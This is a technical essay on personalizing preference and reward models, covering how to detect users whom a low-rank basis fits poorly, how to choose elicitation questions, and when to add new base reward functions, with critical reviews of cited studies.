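Gras, Brun and Boyer (2017), in *Can Matrix Factorization Improve the Accuracy of Recommendations*, studied 123,053 people who had rated movies on MovieLens. Before fitting a matrix factorization model, they labeled the 6% with the most unusual ratings as gray sheep. The median error, on a scale from 0.5 to 5 stars, was 1.18 for gray sheep and 0.78 for everyone else. The median for all users was 0.80, so it barely reflected the larger error for gray sheep. Scarce data doesn't explain the difference between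 the groups, since gray sheep had rated 103 movies on average.

Gras and colleagues then tried three remedies. Training a model only on gray sheep users raised their error to 1.27, presumably because these users have little in common with one another. Giving them more weight in a joint model didn't help either. The third remedy was to train a separate model for each gray sheep user on that person's ratings and those of the most similar ordinary users. In a sample of 300 gray sheep users, this reduced the error for 72%, and by more than 10% for 54%. When each model used 1,500 similar users, the median error fell to 1.06.

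That result suggests that many gray sheep are more like B than like C. If they had rated at random and the standard model had already captured each user's average rating, no other model could have improved on it. But Gras and colleagues compared their models only with standard factorization. They could have also tested a constant guess at each user's average rating, the counterpart of a 50% prediction, to see whether the standard model was less accurate than that guess for these users. They also think one model per person would require too many resources for a real system.

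A hard switch in a recommender can also work in the opposite direction, moving unusual users off the community's model. *Fulfilling the Needs of Gray-Sheep Users in Recommender Systems, A Clustering Solution* (Ghazanfar and Prugel-Bennett, 2011) switched users whose similarity to every cluster was below a threshold to a model trained on descriptions of the movies they had rated. The error for these users fell by 5.39% on MovieLens and 11.35% on FilmTrust, a smaller movie site.

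The larger gain, on FilmTrust, is weaker evidence than it looks because the description-based model was also better there for users in general. On MovieLens it wasn't better in general, but only 18 of 943 users were switched to it. Ghazanfar and Prugel-Bennett also chose the thresholds, 0.1 and 0.3, to minimize error for the users who stayed with the community's model, so a threshold chosen to benefit the switched users might be different.

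A more recent method has a similar weakness. In *GTMedoids*, Boualaoui, Zellou and Ajallouda (2026) derive their threshold from the number of clusters and the spread of the clusters' weights, not from a false-alarm rate or the harm a mistake would cause. They warn that outlier methods can flag people just for having rated few items. Because no public dataset labels gray sheep, they judge detection by whether the flagged users have high errors, which can't distinguish unusual taste from random ratings.

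### The fairness objection

Falling back to a population model treats unusual users as if they had the majority's preferences, and the harm to them barely shows in average scores. If 5% of users were like B and the rest were typical, the population model's average log loss would be 0.548 instead of 0.529, a difference most developers would ignore.

Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *PAFO*, using two datasets they had adapted so that about 15% of users had uncommon preferences. Their comparison included a shared model, VPL and two other personalized models, GPO and P-RLHF. GPO learns to predict a user's choices from a few examples, and P-RLHF learns a vector for each user. Their own method, PAFO, trains a specialist model for each preference group and then a single model to reproduce the specialists' reward gaps.

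| Model | PersonalLLM, all users | PersonalLLM, minority | DSP, all users | DSP, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 83.2% | 56.7% | 71.7% | 31.5% |
| VPL | 81.3% | 50.3% | 70.2% | 30.9% |
| GPO | 80.6% | 34.0% | 71.6% | 33.7% |
| P-RLHF | 86.5% | 70.3% | 77.1% | 69.7% |
| PAFO | 88.7% | 75.0% | 78.1% | 74.5% |

On DSP, the shared model is right 72% of the time overall but only 31% of the time for minority users, which is worse than chance. Falling back to it would be unfair to those users.

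One argument for fallback is that a wrong personal model may be worse than the population model, and the PersonalLLM results partly support this. VPL and GPO are both less accurate than the shared model for minority users, GPO by 23 points. User B's log loss is also higher with another user's weights than with the population's.

But P-RLHF and PAFO do much better than the shared model for the same minorities, so the reply justifies falling back only when the personal model is bad. These minorities were present in the training data, though. On DSP, each of the three uncommon preferences belonged to 5% of users, which was enough for a model to learn it. The results don't show that either method would help B, whose preference may be missing from the training data.

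*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with eight simulated users. A shared reward model failed for one user who agreed with the majority vote only 33% of the time. A model trained on that user's answers alone captured the unusual preferences, but it had far more answers than a real person would give. In a separate test with new users, using the reward model of the most similar existing user did only slightly better than using the shared one, so a near match is not a reliable substitute for fallback.

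Dong and colleagues also give a reason to keep the population model for some questions even when it fits a user badly. Fitting reward models to individuals reduced the models' scores on safety and reasoning benchmarks by up to 20%. A developer could reasonably personalize tone and length while still using the shared model to score responses to dangerous requests.

To see whether fallback is harming unusual users, the developer can test the population model against a 50% prediction on the flagged users as a group, using comparisons that were not used to flag them. The average log loss for 200 people like B, with 15 answers each, would have a standard error of about 0.014. The difference of 0.217 between the two defaults would be far larger than that error.

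## Asking the user for more comparisons

A developer who doubts a user's weights can also ask the user more questions before deciding what to do. This helps anyone who has answered too few, but it helps user B only if the new questions vary something the basis leaves out. The usual ways of choosing questions aren't designed to do that.

### How PReF chooses a question

Shenfeld and colleagues choose each question to shrink the uncertainty about the user's weights as fast as possible. After a random first comparison, PReF repeats five steps:

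1. Fit the weights ŵ to all the answers so far by penalized logistic regression.
2. Compute the Hessian H at ŵ.
3. Find the direction that the answers determine least. For a comparison with difference vector Δ, the confidence set allows a prediction error of up to ζ√(ΔᵀH⁻¹Δ). Among difference vectors of equal length, the error is largest for ν, the eigenvector of H⁻¹ with the largest eigenvalue.
4. Generate two responses with base rewards of ν/2 and −ν/2, so that they differ by ν.
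5. Ask the user which one is better, and start again.

Suppose a user has answered four comparisons, and in three of them the more concise response was also the more formal one. If the fitted weights are near zero and the penalty is negligible, H has 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 off it. The value of ΔᵀH⁻¹Δ is 1.33 for a pair in which one response is both more concise and more formal. It is 4 for a pair in which one response is more concise and the other more formal, so PReF shows the user a pair of this second kind next. Either answer reduces the value from 4 to about 2.

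With simulated users, 15 comparisons chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. PReF also chose the first 15 comparisons in the study with volunteers, but no volunteers answered random ones, so the size of the gain with real people is unknown.

The advantage of adaptively chosen questions over random ones may be much smaller in other settings. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPE, which asks simulated users directly how much they want qualities such as humor or formal definitions. Five adaptively chosen questions did as well as six random ones.

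### Why these questions don't look for misfit

PReF scores a question by Δ, which contains only base rewards. A difference in sources adds nothing to this score, so the two responses differ in sources only by chance. If one pair in five differs in sources, the score test for sources needs about 33 answers from B, instead of 7, to reach an expected z-score of 1.96. Meanwhile, the confidence set keeps shrinking, as it does with random questions.

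The chosen questions can even make formality a proxy for sources. A language model that writes a more formal response for step 4 may well also add citations. If formality and citations coincide in three out of four generated pairs, as in the earlier example, B's weights again approach (0, 0.80). On ordinary responses, where formality and sources are unrelated, these weights have a log loss of 0.77.

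Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, point out that active learning relies on the model twice, to choose the data and to interpret them. They split the squared prediction error into three terms:

error = (best permitted − truth)² + (fitted − best permitted)² + 2(best permitted − truth)(fitted − best permitted),

averaged over the cases in which the model will be used. For B, the best permitted prediction is always 50% and the truth is 88% or 12%, so the misspecification term is 0.145 whatever questions the developer asks. The weights (0, 0.80) add an estimation term of 0.036, which is entirely due to the choice of questions. The last term is zero for B because sources and formality are unrelated in ordinary use. In other problems it can be negative, and the two errors then partly cancel.

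Their selection rule favors questions that are informative, resemble those the model will meet later, and draw different predictions from the current fit and a stand-in for the best permitted fit. In three simulated problems with a wrong model, questions chosen this way led to better predictions than random questions or those chosen by the standard rule. But the rule would not lead the developer to ask about sources. If B's fitted weights are (0.4, −0.5) and the best permitted weights are (0, 0), the two fits' predictions differ most for pairs in which one response is more concise and the other more formal.

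*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) chooses the questions that are most informative under the worst-case answer distribution within a fixed distance of the assumed model. Without that limit, the worst case would be answers independent of the parameters, and no question would be worth asking. B is nearly that case, since B's answers to independently varied pairs carry no information about concision or formality. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) replaces the likelihood with a more general loss. This method does about as well as standard design when the model is right and tends to do better when the model is wrong. Both methods make estimation more robust, but neither adds a feature that the model lacks.

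*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) describes a trade-off in which a more restrictive model of the feedback lowers the error one can measure but may raise the misspecification error, which one can't measure. PReF's small basis is a restriction of this kind, and it is part of the reason PReF's uncertainty falls quickly.

Other elicitation methods discard every preference function that is inconsistent with the answers. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) constructs cases, for choices under risk, in which assuming the wrong family of functions leads the method to exclude the person's true preferences. B's answers would rule out every function. When the better-sourced response is also more concise and more formal, B's choice implies that the two weights have a positive sum, but when it is less concise and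 less formal, B's choice implies a negative sum. Having no functions left would be a useful warning, but a single careless answer can also cause this. The paper allows for a fixed share of mistaken answers, which would delay the warning.

### Questions that test the fit

The cleanest test uses pairs of responses that every base function scores equally. Δ is then zero, so any weights predict 50%. The developer doesn't need to fit weights, and neither a penalty nor LoRe's constraint can distort the result. A user who reliably prefers one kind of response in such pairs has a preference that the basis can't represent. The developer should randomize which response comes first.

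To find such pairs, the developer can generate many responses to a prompt, keep the pairs with nearly equal base rewards, and pick those whose frozen embeddings differ most. The base rewards depend on only a small part of the embedding, so two responses can have similar base rewards and very different embeddings. Many of the differences will be ones nobody cares about, such as punctuation. It seems better to have a language model change one named feature of a response and then check that the base rewards stayed the same.

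Tied pairs are no more efficient than ordinary ones for B, because B ignores concision and formality anyway. They help more with users who have tastes both inside and outside the basis. Someone with true weights (2, 1, 2) often decides ordinary comparisons on concision or formality, and the score test for sources takes about 12 answers to reach an expected z-score of 1.96, compared with 7 when the pairs are tied.

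#### Ten candidate features

A developer who doesn't know which feature is missing can vary several at once. Suppose a user answers n tied pairs, and each of ten candidate features favors one response or the other, independently of the rest. If the user picks the response that a feature favors in k of the n pairs, the z-score for that feature is

z = (2k − n) / √n,

because the model predicts n/2 such picks with a variance of n/4. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, each of the ten tests gets 0.5%, which requires a z-score of 2.81 in either direction.

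B's expected z-score for sources is again 0.762√n, which reaches 2.81 at n = 13.6, rounded up to 14 answers. An exact count gives a consistent result. B passes by picking the better-sourced response at least 13 times out of 14, which happens 49% of the time. With 16 answers, 14 such picks are enough, and the chance of passing rises to 70%.

With sixteen pairs, the developer can also arrange the features so that any two favor the same response in exactly eight pairs, which keeps a preference for sources from showing up as a preference for humor. The calculation assumes that B notices the sources among ten differences, which may be optimistic. A developer with no list of candidates can still use repeated pairs, but they take more answers.

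#### Pairs on which two models disagree

Statisticians have studied how to choose observations that distinguish two models since at least the 1960s. T-optimal design, which Atkinson and Fedorov introduced in 1975, maximizes a criterion that Harman and Müller (2017), in *A design criterion for symmetric model discrimination*, write as

T = minimum over θ of the average of (η₀(x) − η₁(θ, x))².

Here η₀ is the predictions of the model the experimenter assumes to be true, η₁ is the predictions of a rival model with parameters θ, and the average is over the chosen observations. For a reward model, η₀ would be the richer model's predictions and θ the low-rank model's weights.

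T takes the minimum over θ because the low-rank model may match the richer model's predictions with some weights but not others. Suppose the developer asks B only about pairs in which the better-sourced response is also more concise and more formal. The richer model gives that response an 88% chance of being chosen. The low-rank model gives it 50% with weights of zero, but 88% with weights of (1, 1). T is therefore zero, and B's answers can't distinguish the models, however many B gives.

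Yes/no answers require a later version of the T-optimality criterion, which replaces the squared difference with the KL divergence. When the models are nested, as they are here, T-optimal designs give the likelihood-ratio test its greatest power against small departures. *Robust T-optimal discriminating designs* (2013) used a small simulation and found a similar gain in power for the standard F-test between two polynomials.

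T depends on η₀, which the developer doesn't know. The developer can average T over a prior, but the resulting optimization is hard, according to *Efficient computation of Bayesian optimal discriminating designs* (2015). An older rule by Hunter and Reiner (1965), described in *Robust Discrimination Designs*, is easier to apply. Under this rule, the developer fits both models after every answer and next asks about the pair for which their predictions differ most. A developer could do this with a few hundred candidate pairs.

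The rule also escapes the trap above. Once the low-rank weights have moved to (1, 1), the models' predictions differ most on pairs in which the better-sourced response is less concise and less formal. The low-rank model gives that response a 12% chance of being preferred, and the richer model gives it 88%. But early on, the richer model needs a short list of features or a strong penalty to keep it from fitting noise.

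### Aiming questions at neglected features

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) applies a similar idea to robots. A person demonstrates a task, such as carrying a cup of coffee, but attends to only some of the relevant features. The robot sorts its candidate features into well-taught, neglected and irrelevant ones. It keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, assumes nothing about the neglected ones, and pulls the weights of the irrelevant ones toward zero. It then uses a standard information-maximizing rule to choose questions about the neglected features.

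The same change would work in PReF. If the developer adds a weight for sources and penalizes it very weakly, H has almost no curvature in that weight's direction, so step 3 selects that direction. PReF's rule is good at exploring uncertainty about features already in the model, so the developer has to add the candidate features to the model first.

In simulation, this approach beat standard question selection by 13% after five questions and 11% after ten. Merker and colleagues also tested explanations that tell people which feature to attend to. In a study with 12 participants, the new prior and the explanations each improved the learned reward significantly, and using both improved it further. The explanations also made the questions easier and reduced the reported workload. However, the researchers supplied the correct list of neglected features, so the study doesn't show how well the method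 works when the diagnosis is wrong. In that case, the method discards a good estimate and needs new answers to replace it.

Explanations can also lead people to look only at the named feature, which reveals whether they like it but not how much it matters compared with other features. In the simulations with one neglected feature, explanations helped at first and then made the learned reward worse. Some participants also disliked having to ignore the other features. When the goal is to detect misfit, mentioning sources may also make people favor them, so the developer should confirm the preference on pairs without an explanation.

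CAPE depends even more on its list of features. It uses correlations between preferences to predict the ones it doesn't ask about, and without these correlations it barely improved on the population average. If most people who want sources also want formality, CAPE will infer, perhaps wrongly, that B wants formality because B wants sources. The evaluation provides little evidence about rare tastes because Bose, Li and their coauthors removed criteria that fewer than three users cared about.

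### Asking for reasons

A remark such as "I wanted to see the sources" can save many comparisons, because the developer then has only one feature to test. People don't always know why they chose something, so the developer should treat the stated reason as a hypothesis and check it on new pairs. The best time to ask for a reason is after a tied pair, since nothing in the basis can explain a preference for either response.

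*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) compared two kinds of simulated users, those who only answer questions and those who also comment on the summaries they receive. When users commented, the rate at which language models satisfied their hidden preferences was often close to 100%. But the paper describes such comments as impractical to expect in ordinary use, so an application would probably have to ask for them.

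Language models don't always ask good questions. In an earlier benchmark cited by CAPE's developers, 29% of attempts to elicit preferences led to a response that fit the user worse than a generic one. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to ask better questions. The method starts with a complete user profile, generates questions about it, and removes the answers one at a time. The model then learns to reverse the process by asking for what is missing. It may not learn to ask about a preference that no training profile contains, so an open question like "What made you choose this one?" is a useful addition.

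### Dividing a small budget

Tied pairs test the fit but add nothing to H, so they don't improve the weights of a user like A. Suppose the developer can ask 20 questions and uses nine for tied pairs that differ in sources. The test then detects B 71% of the time. With two base functions, A's loss from estimation error rises from about 0.050 to 0.091, because A now gives only 11 ordinary answers.

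If a weight for sources could then reduce B's log loss by the full 0.328, the nine questions would be worth asking when more than about 15% of users are like B. With eight base functions, the threshold is about 40%. Asking every user a separate block of test questions is therefore hard to justify, but it may be worthwhile for users who show another sign of misfit.

It is usually better to use the same questions to estimate the user's weights and to test whether the model fits. In the running example, sources vary independently of concision and formality, so an ordinary comparison tests for B's preference without making A's weights less precise. With PReF, the developer could generate several pairs that differ by about ν and choose among them so that sources favor each side equally often. There are also formal methods for combining the two aims. *Optimal discrimination designs for semi-parametric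 models* (2016) cites Atkinson's DT-optimum designs (2008), which are meant for both model discrimination and parameter estimation. A simpler option is to consider only questions that keep, say, 90% of the information about the weights, and choose the ones that best test fit.

### When to stop

A developer can use PReF's uncertainty to see when more questions would hardly improve the weights. With K base functions and m answers so far, one more answer reduces the expected log loss by about K/(2m²). For eight base functions, that is 0.01 after 20 answers and 0.0025 after 40.

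Since this uncertainty doesn't measure misfit, the developer needs a separate rule for when to stop testing the fit. The developer can use tied pairs that differ in sources and, after each answer, divide the likelihood of all the answers so far under B's preference by their likelihood under a 50% prediction. Abraham Wald's sequential test, from the 1940s, stops when such a ratio crosses an upper or lower limit. With limits of 20 and 0.2, the test takes about eight answers on average for B and five for someone indifferent to sources. It flags B about 90% of the time and the indifferent user about 3% of the time. To detect people who dislike sources as well, the developer can average this ratio with the one for the opposite preference, which takes about two more answers.

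The lower limit saves effort for people whose preferences fit the model. They find tied pairs tedious because they have to choose between responses they like equally. Shenfeld and colleagues let their volunteers choose neither response, and the same option would help here. Frequent "neither" answers to tied pairs are also evidence that the tested features don't matter to the user.

Users also differ in their tolerance for questions. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) includes simulated users who want at least three questions, answer only at the beginning, accept only multiple choice, or want no questions. For that last group, the developer can test the fit only on their choices in ordinary use, where the features are likely to be correlated.

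## Adding new base reward functions

When users have a stable preference outside the basis, asking them more questions won't help the model represent it, so the developer has to add something to the model, usually a new base reward function. In the running example, a function for sources would reduce user B's log loss from 0.693 to 0.365. But it would also add one more weight to estimate for every other user, so the developer has to check that enough people need the function.

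### The expansion procedure

1. Gather the users flagged by the misfit tests and divide them at random into a discovery group and a validation group.
2. Fit each discovery user's weights and compute the errors yᵢ − p̂ᵢ. Multiply each error by that comparison's difference vector in the frozen embedding, after removing the part that the base functions predict, and add up the products. The result, gᵤ, points in the direction in which the user's choices depart from the model.
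3. Find the direction along which the vectors gᵤ vary most, which is the leading eigenvector of Σ gᵤgᵤᵀ.
4. Add this direction to the basis as a new base function.
5. Refit all the weights of each validation user, once with the new function and once without it.
6. Keep the new function only if it lowers the validation users' log loss on held-out comparisons.

Step 3 uses an eigenvector instead of the average of the vectors gᵤ because opposite tastes would cancel in an average. The developer should first rescale the embedding so that random errors produce the same variance in every direction. Otherwise, the eigenvector may reflect only whatever varies most between responses, such as length. Users like C add noise but no shared direction.

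The validation group is necessary because the new direction fits the discovery users' errors partly by chance. Predictions for flagged users also tend to improve on new comparisons even if the developer changes nothing, since some of these users were flagged partly by chance. A fair test therefore compares the old and new models on the same held-out answers.

#### How many users it takes

Finding an unknown direction takes far more data than testing a known one. Suppose the screening example's 650 flagged users, of whom 160 are like B, have answered 15 comparisons each, and half of them form the discovery group. Let θ be the extra variance along the sources direction, relative to chance. Here θ is about 2. By a standard result on random matrices, the leading eigenvector contains information about the shared direction only if

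θ² × (number of users) > (number of directions searched).

With all 4,096 directions of a LoRe embedding, this requires more than 1,024 discovery users, so 325 users would yield a meaningless direction. Reaching a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the true direction would take about 14,000 users. If the developer searches only 100 directions that include the sources direction, 325 users are enough to reach about 0.89. These figures assume that the directions are uncorrelated.

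With a similarity of 0.89, the new function reduces B's log loss to about 0.42 instead of 0.365. If the developer fits the weights on 15 comparisons, estimation error from the new function also adds about 0.033 to each validation user's log loss. The average log loss in the validation group therefore falls by only about 0.034, although it falls much more for a quarter of the group. If fewer than about 12% shared B's taste, the function would fail the test. Shrinking the new weight toward zero reduces the added error for everyone else.

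### Keeping existing users' weights valid

The simplest way to keep predictions for existing users the same is to leave the old base functions unchanged and give these users a default weight of zero on the new one. Some of them may care about sources too, so the developer can run the score test for the new direction on their stored comparisons and refit the weights of those with a significant result.

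Refitting should adjust the old weights as well as the new one. When formality is a proxy for sources, B's weights are (0, 0.80). If we added a weight for sources without changing the others, B's weights would still reflect a taste for formality that B doesn't have.

If the developer retrains the whole basis, the old weights may no longer apply, because invertible linear combinations of the base functions can represent the same rewards. Suppose the new base functions are concision plus formality, concision minus formality, and sources. User A's weights, previously (2, 1) for concision and formality, must become (1.5, 0.5, 0). If the developer kept them as (2, 1, 0), the model would give A weights of 3 for concision and 1 for formality.

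Let V and V′ hold the old and new base functions as directions in the embedding, and let Σ be the average of the products of embedding differences with themselves. The converted weights are

w′ = Rw, where R = (V′ᵀΣV′)⁻¹V′ᵀΣV.

This least-squares conversion needs no new answers from users. It is exact if the new span contains the old one. Otherwise, the remaining error measures how much the old users lose. Stored covariance matrices and outlier thresholds need the same conversion.

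Penalties and constraints can still make the fit depend on the choice of coordinates. PReF penalizes the squared length of the weights. For A, this falls from 5 to 2.5 in the new coordinates, so a refit would shrink A's preferences less. Eldagla and colleagues avoid this by penalizing the reward directions. When they need axes to interpret, they derive them from how users' reward directions differ.

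Converted weights may violate LoRe's constraint by being negative or not summing to one. If the new sources function has the same size as the others, the best permitted weights for B are (0, 0, 1), with a log loss of 0.433. Doubling its size would reduce the loss to 0.365. Someone who dislikes sources would need another function with the opposite sign.

### One unusual user or a missing group

A new base function is worthwhile only if several people need it. If one user's answers suggest that they care about sources, the developer can run the score test for sources on everyone else. With 1,000 other users and 15 comparisons each, about 17 people like B would raise the sum of the squared z-scores three standard deviations above the value expected by chance. A smaller group could go undetected, so a negative result doesn't prove that no one else shares the preference.

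#### A private correction term

For a lone user, the developer can add a correction that applies to nobody else. Pal, Varshney and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-Efficient Personalization*, write each user's parameters as a shared low-rank part plus a sparse personal vector. For a reward model, this becomes

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y) + b_u · e(x, y),

where at most s entries of b_u are nonzero. Without this limit, b_u could fit any 15 answers perfectly.

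Their algorithm updates the personal vectors, the user weights and the shared basis in turn, holding the other two fixed each time. After updating a personal vector, it sets the small entries to zero. For linear regression with Gaussian inputs, they prove that this recovers all the parameters if the number of samples per user is at least of order max(s, K³) and the total is at least of order sdK⁴, where d is the dimension of the embedding. These orders omit constants and logarithms, so they describe how the required number of samples grows but not how many questions to ask. Yes/no answers would require more samples.

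For user B, searching every coordinate of the embedding took 33 comparisons, and searching a list of 20 named concepts took 16.

The list also makes sparsity more plausible, since a preference for sources is probably spread over many coordinates of the embedding. The correction can then use a few concept scores instead of e(x, y). Another option is a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents an embedding using many features, only a few of which are active at once. Eldagla and colleagues used one with 16,384 features to interpret their population direction. B would need about 38 comparisons to search that many features, if one of them represented sources.

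A private correction term also has a practical advantage. In the privacy scheme of Pal and colleagues, a server publishes only the shared basis, and each user keeps their own weights and correction. But a developer who never sees the corrections can't tell when many users have the same one, and so can't move it into the basis.

### Features missing from the embedding

If the frozen embedding doesn't record whether a response cites sources, neither a new linear base function nor a sparse correction can represent B's preference. Failing to find a direction for this preference doesn't show that the embedding lacks the information, because the developer may just have too few answers.

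A better test uses a linear classifier, called a probe, and doesn't need users' answers. The developer collects pairs of responses labeled by which one has more sources, and trains the probe to predict the label from the difference between the two responses' embeddings. These labels are easy to get, so the developer can collect thousands. The developer should then test the probe on real responses to new prompts.

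If the probe is right 90% of the time, a base function built from it could predict about 80% of B's choices, close to the limit of 88%. If the probe is right only 60% of the time, the base function could predict only about 58%. In that case, the developer should try a small neural network on the same embeddings. If the network succeeds, the embeddings contain the information in a nonlinear form, and a nonlinear base function would be enough. If it also fails despite ample data, the developer probably needs a different embedding.

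A developer who doesn't know which feature is missing can't label pairs for it, but can still compare a linear model of the embedding with a richer model. If a model that takes the responses themselves as input predicts users' held-out choices and a well-trained linear model of the embedding does not, the embedding is probably why the linear model fails.

The easiest fix is to compute the missing feature separately, for instance by counting citations, and add it to the basis. Barreto and colleagues note that their architecture makes it easy to add handcrafted features. Otherwise, the developer can retrain the network beneath the base functions with data that identify the raters.

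Learning a nonlinear function for each user from a few answers is unlikely to work. Barreto and colleagues froze a language model and trained small networks of three or five hidden layers on top of it. The networks did poorly with ten comparisons per new user, which Barreto and colleagues attribute to the number of parameters. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), instead applies a low-rank update to the parameters of all the users' reward models together, which allows individual adaptation without assuming that everyone shares one representation.

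After changing the embedding, the developer can refit each user's weights from stored comparisons. If the comparisons are no longer available, the developer can score a large set of responses with the user's old reward function and choose the new weights that best reproduce those scores.

### Why a broader basis needs more people

A basis can only include tastes that appear among the training raters. If 1% of people share B's taste, a random sample of 100 raters has a 37% chance of containing none of them, and asking those raters more questions won't change that chance.

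Barreto and colleagues express the dependence on raters as a bound. Suppose m randomly chosen raters answer n comparisons each, and the loss is capped and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. For any one model chosen in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between its average loss on these answers and its expected loss over the whole population is at most

(1/3m) · [g + √(g² + 18gm(W/n + B))], where g = ln(2/δ).

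W is the within-rater variance, which measures how much the loss varies between comparisons answered by the same person, averaged over people. More answers per rater average this variation out, so the bound divides W by n. B is the between-rater variance, which measures how much people's average losses differ. B is large when the model describes some people well and others badly. More answers from the same raters don't reduce its effect, because they don't make the sample of people more representative.

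The table gives the bound for W = 0.04, B = 0.01 and 95% confidence.

| Raters | Answers per rater | Total answers | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.047 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.043 |
| 100 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.006 |

For a fixed total number of answers, the bound is lowest with one answer per rater. That design is impractical for learning a basis, because a single answer provides almost no information about a person's weights. A better compromise is probably to recruit as many raters as possible and ask each just enough questions to estimate their weights.

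For a model chosen by fitting the data, a similar bound replaces g with ln(2N/δ), where N is the number of models needed to approximate every model the developer could have chosen. A broader basis increases N. With linear base functions, ln N grows roughly in proportion to the number of coefficients, so doubling the basis requires about twice as many raters for the same guarantee. These are upper bounds, so the actual error may be much smaller. But in Barreto and colleagues' experiments with simulated users, accuracy on new users improved with the number of training raters.

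### How many base functions to use

With 40 answers per user, PReF gained little from using more than six base functions. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the singular values of the training data also leveled off at about six. To compute these values, the developer arranges the answers in a matrix with one row per user and one column per pair of responses. Each singular value measures how much of the variation one pattern of agreement and disagreement explains. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest using the "elbow", where the values stop falling steeply, to choose K without training a model for every candidate.

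The elbow is an easy starting point, but it can miss small groups. Suppose 1,500 users each judge 100 of 3,000 pairs, so that 50 people judge each pair. About 37 users would have to share a taste as strong as B's before its singular value stood out from noise. The method also requires many people to judge the same pairs, which rules out the original PRISM data.

The best K also depends on how many answers each user gives. With 40 answers, an extra weight adds about 0.0125 to a user's expected log loss. If the new function lowers the log loss of people like B by 0.328, adding it reduces the average loss across users when at least 4% of them are like B. With ten answers per user, at least 15% must be like B. A result like PReF's six functions therefore doesn't hold for applications that collect much more or much less data per person.

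Adding functions can also cause the model to overfit the training users. Each function adds 4,096 coefficients in a LoRe model, and with five or more functions, LoRe memorized nearly all of its training comparisons. Barreto and colleagues warn that with too many features, their model could effectively become a separate reward model for each rater. New users would then gain little from the basis. The developer should choose the number of functions, K, by performance on held-out users, and report results for flagged users separately.

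Using more base functions than there are underlying criteria isn't always harmful. Barreto and colleagues simulated users who judged by 13 features, and models with 32 or more learned features stayed accurate even when the users' tastes varied widely. Shenfeld and colleagues found that more training data consistently improved PReF's base functions, so a basis that overfits now may be a reasonable size once the dataset grows.

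### Bases that change as users arrive

The developer can also update the basis after each user instead of waiting for a group of flagged users. In subspace tracking, an algorithm fits each new, partly observed vector to the current subspace, then rotates the subspace slightly toward the part of the vector that the subspace doesn't capture. GROUSE, which Balzano, Nowak and Recht introduced in 2010, works this way and uses the same residual as matched subspace detection.

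GROUSE keeps K fixed, so it suits a population whose tastes drift slowly. It is less suitable when a group's preferences are missing from the model. If many users like B arrived, the rotation could turn the formality function partly into a sources function, and predictions for users who care about formality would become less accurate.

Cao, Liu and Vempala (2021), in *Provable Lifelong Learning of Representations*, let the number of features grow. Their algorithm first tries to learn each new task from the existing features. If the error is too high, it learns the task directly from the input and adds the result as a new feature. A refinement step can then compress the features to at most 2K, where K is the true number, without using more data. For M tasks, input dimension d and target error ε, the total number of samples is of order

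dK^1.5/ε + KM/ε,

ignoring logarithms. The first part pays for learning the features and the second for fitting every task to them. With K = 8 and d = 4,096, learning a task directly takes roughly 500 times as many samples as fitting it to known features. No user will answer that many questions, so a reward model has to pool users instead. Cao and colleagues also assume noiseless labels, under which a high error always means a missing feature. Applied unchanged to people, their rule would add a useless function for every user like C.

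A Bayesian alternative is to use the Indian buffet process (Griffiths and Ghahramani, 2005) as a prior. Each new user then adopts existing functions with probability proportional to their popularity and occasionally introduces new ones. The expected number of functions after N users is α(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) for a constant α. With α = 2, that is about 15 functions after 1,000 users and 20 after 10,000.

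This prior treats private corrections and shared functions alike. A function starts with one user and becomes shared if others adopt it. But a prior on the number of functions doesn't help determine a new function's direction, which would still be very uncertain after 15 answers from a single user.

### Giving hard-to-fit users more weight

A developer can also keep the number of base functions fixed and train them to serve poorly fitted users better. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with Meta Reward Modeling (MRM). For each training user, MRM starts from shared initial weights and takes one gradient step on a small part of the user's comparisons. It then measures the loss on the rest and uses it to improve both the initial weights and the base functions. A new user's weights start from the learned initial weights, so a few comparisons can be enough to adapt them.

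MRM multiplies each user's loss Lᵤ by

σ((Lᵤ − τ)/γ),

where τ is a threshold that separates the hardest users in each training batch from the rest, and γ controls how sharply the weight changes. Users with a high loss therefore have more influence on the basis. But B and C have the same loss under the original basis, so MRM initially gives them the same extra weight, although no basis can predict C's answers.

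Cai and colleagues report that MRM beats all the other methods they tested. On PRISM, the details are less impressive:

| Model | Accuracy, unseen users | Accuracy, worst-predicted 10% of unseen users |
|---|---|---|
| Full MRM | 64.9% | 37.9% |
| Without extra weight for hard users | 64.5% | 37.2% |
| Without meta-learning | 63.1% | 36.1% |

The extra weight adds 0.4 points overall and 0.7 points for the worst-predicted users. Both gains are within the variation between random splits of the users, which has a standard deviation of about 0.4 to 0.9 points. An average over 20 splits is more precise than a single split, so the extra weight may help slightly, but most of the improvement comes from meta-learning.

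The comparison with other methods is also weaker than it first appears. Cai and colleagues mark MRM's advantage as statistically significant only when MRM uses embeddings from a newer pretrained reward model, while most of the competing methods used an older one. With the older embeddings, MRM scored 64.9% on PRISM overall, half a percentage point above a shared Bradley-Terry model.

Chance alone could explain the low accuracy for the worst-predicted 10% of users. If the model's true accuracy were 65% for every user and each user had ten test comparisons, measured accuracy for the worst-predicted 10% would average about 37%.

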